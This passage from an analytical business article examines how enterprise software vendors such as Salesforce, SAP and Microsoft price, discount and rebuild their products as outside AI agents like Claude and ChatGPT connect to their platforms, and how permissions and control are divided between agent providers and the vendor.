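Charging outside agents is milder than SAP's ban on those that use unapproved routes, and many vendors are also moving their own agents to usage charges. The work-management company monday.com sells seats plus AI credits, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). Pegasystems, HubSpot and Zendesk charge when their AI resolves a customer's case. TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users* reports that Salesforce began charging this way in the summer, with a support agent that is free when a conversation ends with a human taking over, the customer leaving or a bad rating.

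Kishan Chetan, who runs Salesforce's service products, says the company can measure results because it has both the human and the AI sides of the conversation. It usually couldn't measure them for an outside agent. When the sales manager's agent looks up 25 companies, Salesforce has no record of whether the emails went out or any customer renewed. So a vendor can offer to charge for results from its own agent, but it has to charge an outside agent for access. That favours the built-in agent for buyers who worry about paying for failed work.

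Outside agents may catch up on this. 董 reports that OpenAI has begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task. Even a vendor's own measurements can lead to disputes, though. Benioff wants to charge $2 for helping a customer earn $20 or $40, but the payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales may come from a marketing campaign, a change in the product or the time of year.

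### Discounts, Copilot seats and surveys

Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday are also among the companies offering new discounts on AI products, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. The headline attributes the discounts to competition from outside agents. But the article also describes customers as choosier and exhausted by pricing changes, and a vendor might offer the same discount to a customer who would otherwise buy no AI at all.

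Software companies may offer free AI features for reasons other than competition from outside agents. In March Salesforce added ready-made agents to its small-business plans at no extra cost. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argues in TechTarget's *Salesforce adds Agentforce agentic AI to SMB packages* that the company wants to win small customers now and charge for AI use when they grow. Salesforce had already made some Agentforce tools free for larger customers in 2024, before outside agents could do much in its software.

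Microsoft 365 Copilot is the largest test by number of users, but also one of the hardest to interpret. Forrester counted more than 20 million paid seats when it criticized SAP's policy this year. Copilot is a built-in feature when an employee uses it to summarize a Word document, but an outside agent when the same employee asks it about a customer in Salesforce. Microsoft sells one seat for both, so growth in seats doesn't show whether one use is displacing the other. Some people with seats may also rarely use them.

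Surveys of which tools people use would help more. In DSAG's disputed survey, SAP customers used Copilot much more than SAP's own Joule. Even if the gap is real, it seems more likely that Joule never caught on than that it lost users to Copilot. SAP also restricts outside agents, so it is hard to know what its customers would choose if those agents were as easy to connect as Joule.

A vendor could test displacement directly by comparing how often the same employees used its assistant before and after their company connected an outside agent. Salesforce must have the data to do this for Slackbot and Claude. Companies that connect Claude early are probably keener on AI in general and may increase their use of both, so Salesforce would have to account for that.

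### Selling through Claude and ChatGPT

Vendors are further along in rebuilding their products for outside agents than in losing use or revenue. When Salesforce announced Headless 360 in April, it quoted co-founder Parker Harris asking why anyone should ever log into Salesforce again. But competition from Claude can't be the original reason for the work. Computer Weekly's *TDX 2026* (2026) reports that Salesforce says it decided in late 2023 to rebuild its code for AI agents, about a year before MCP existed.

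Salesforce has since made its products available within outside agents. Claudeforce came with 37 ready-made sales skills. In December Salesforce added ChatGPTforce, which connects ChatGPT to customer records through Salesforce's MCP server, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce and OpenAI launch ChatGPTforce*. In OpenAI's example, a seller asks ChatGPT what has changed at an account, then leaves a "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations, to maintain a briefing for the next meeting. If a support problem worsens before then, the dot fetches the details from Salesforce, updates the briefing and alerts the seller in Slack.

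The new Salesforce editions also include a built-in feature for researching accounts, so a seller can prepare for the same meeting with either that feature or an outside agent. One could most easily displace the other here. But Salesforce hasn't turned its assistants into components for Claude or ChatGPT to use. It opened the underlying platform and kept selling its own assistants. Adobe has come closer to the third form of displacement by offering its own agent inside other companies' platforms, though this also gives the agent more places to find users.

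The two kinds of agent are also becoming more alike. OpenAI's models already power Agentforce, Fin and Qualified, and Semjonova cites a research firm's finding that Claude is the default model across Slack. A sales manager asking about Harlow may get an answer from the same model, drawn from the same record, whether she asks Slackbot or Claude. Salesforce has also announced an MCP client for Slackbot, with which Slackbot could act as an outside agent in another company's help desk software.

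Counting usage by model would be misleading, because a rise in Slackbot's use can also be a rise in Claude's. Classifying products by which company runs the agent loop is more useful, because that company writes the instructions, keeps the conversation and bills the customer. By that standard, Slackbot is a built-in feature even when it runs on Claude, and the Salesforce plugin in ChatGPT belongs to an outside agent even though Salesforce helped build it.

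Control is split in a similar way. For the ChatGPT plugin, the customer's ChatGPT administrator decides who can use it and whether it can change records. Salesforce then applies the permissions, business rules and approvals attached to the user's account, and the user reviews each proposed update on screen. If the manager moved from Slackbot to ChatGPT, Salesforce would still decide which records the manager could open, but OpenAI would hold the conversation about them.
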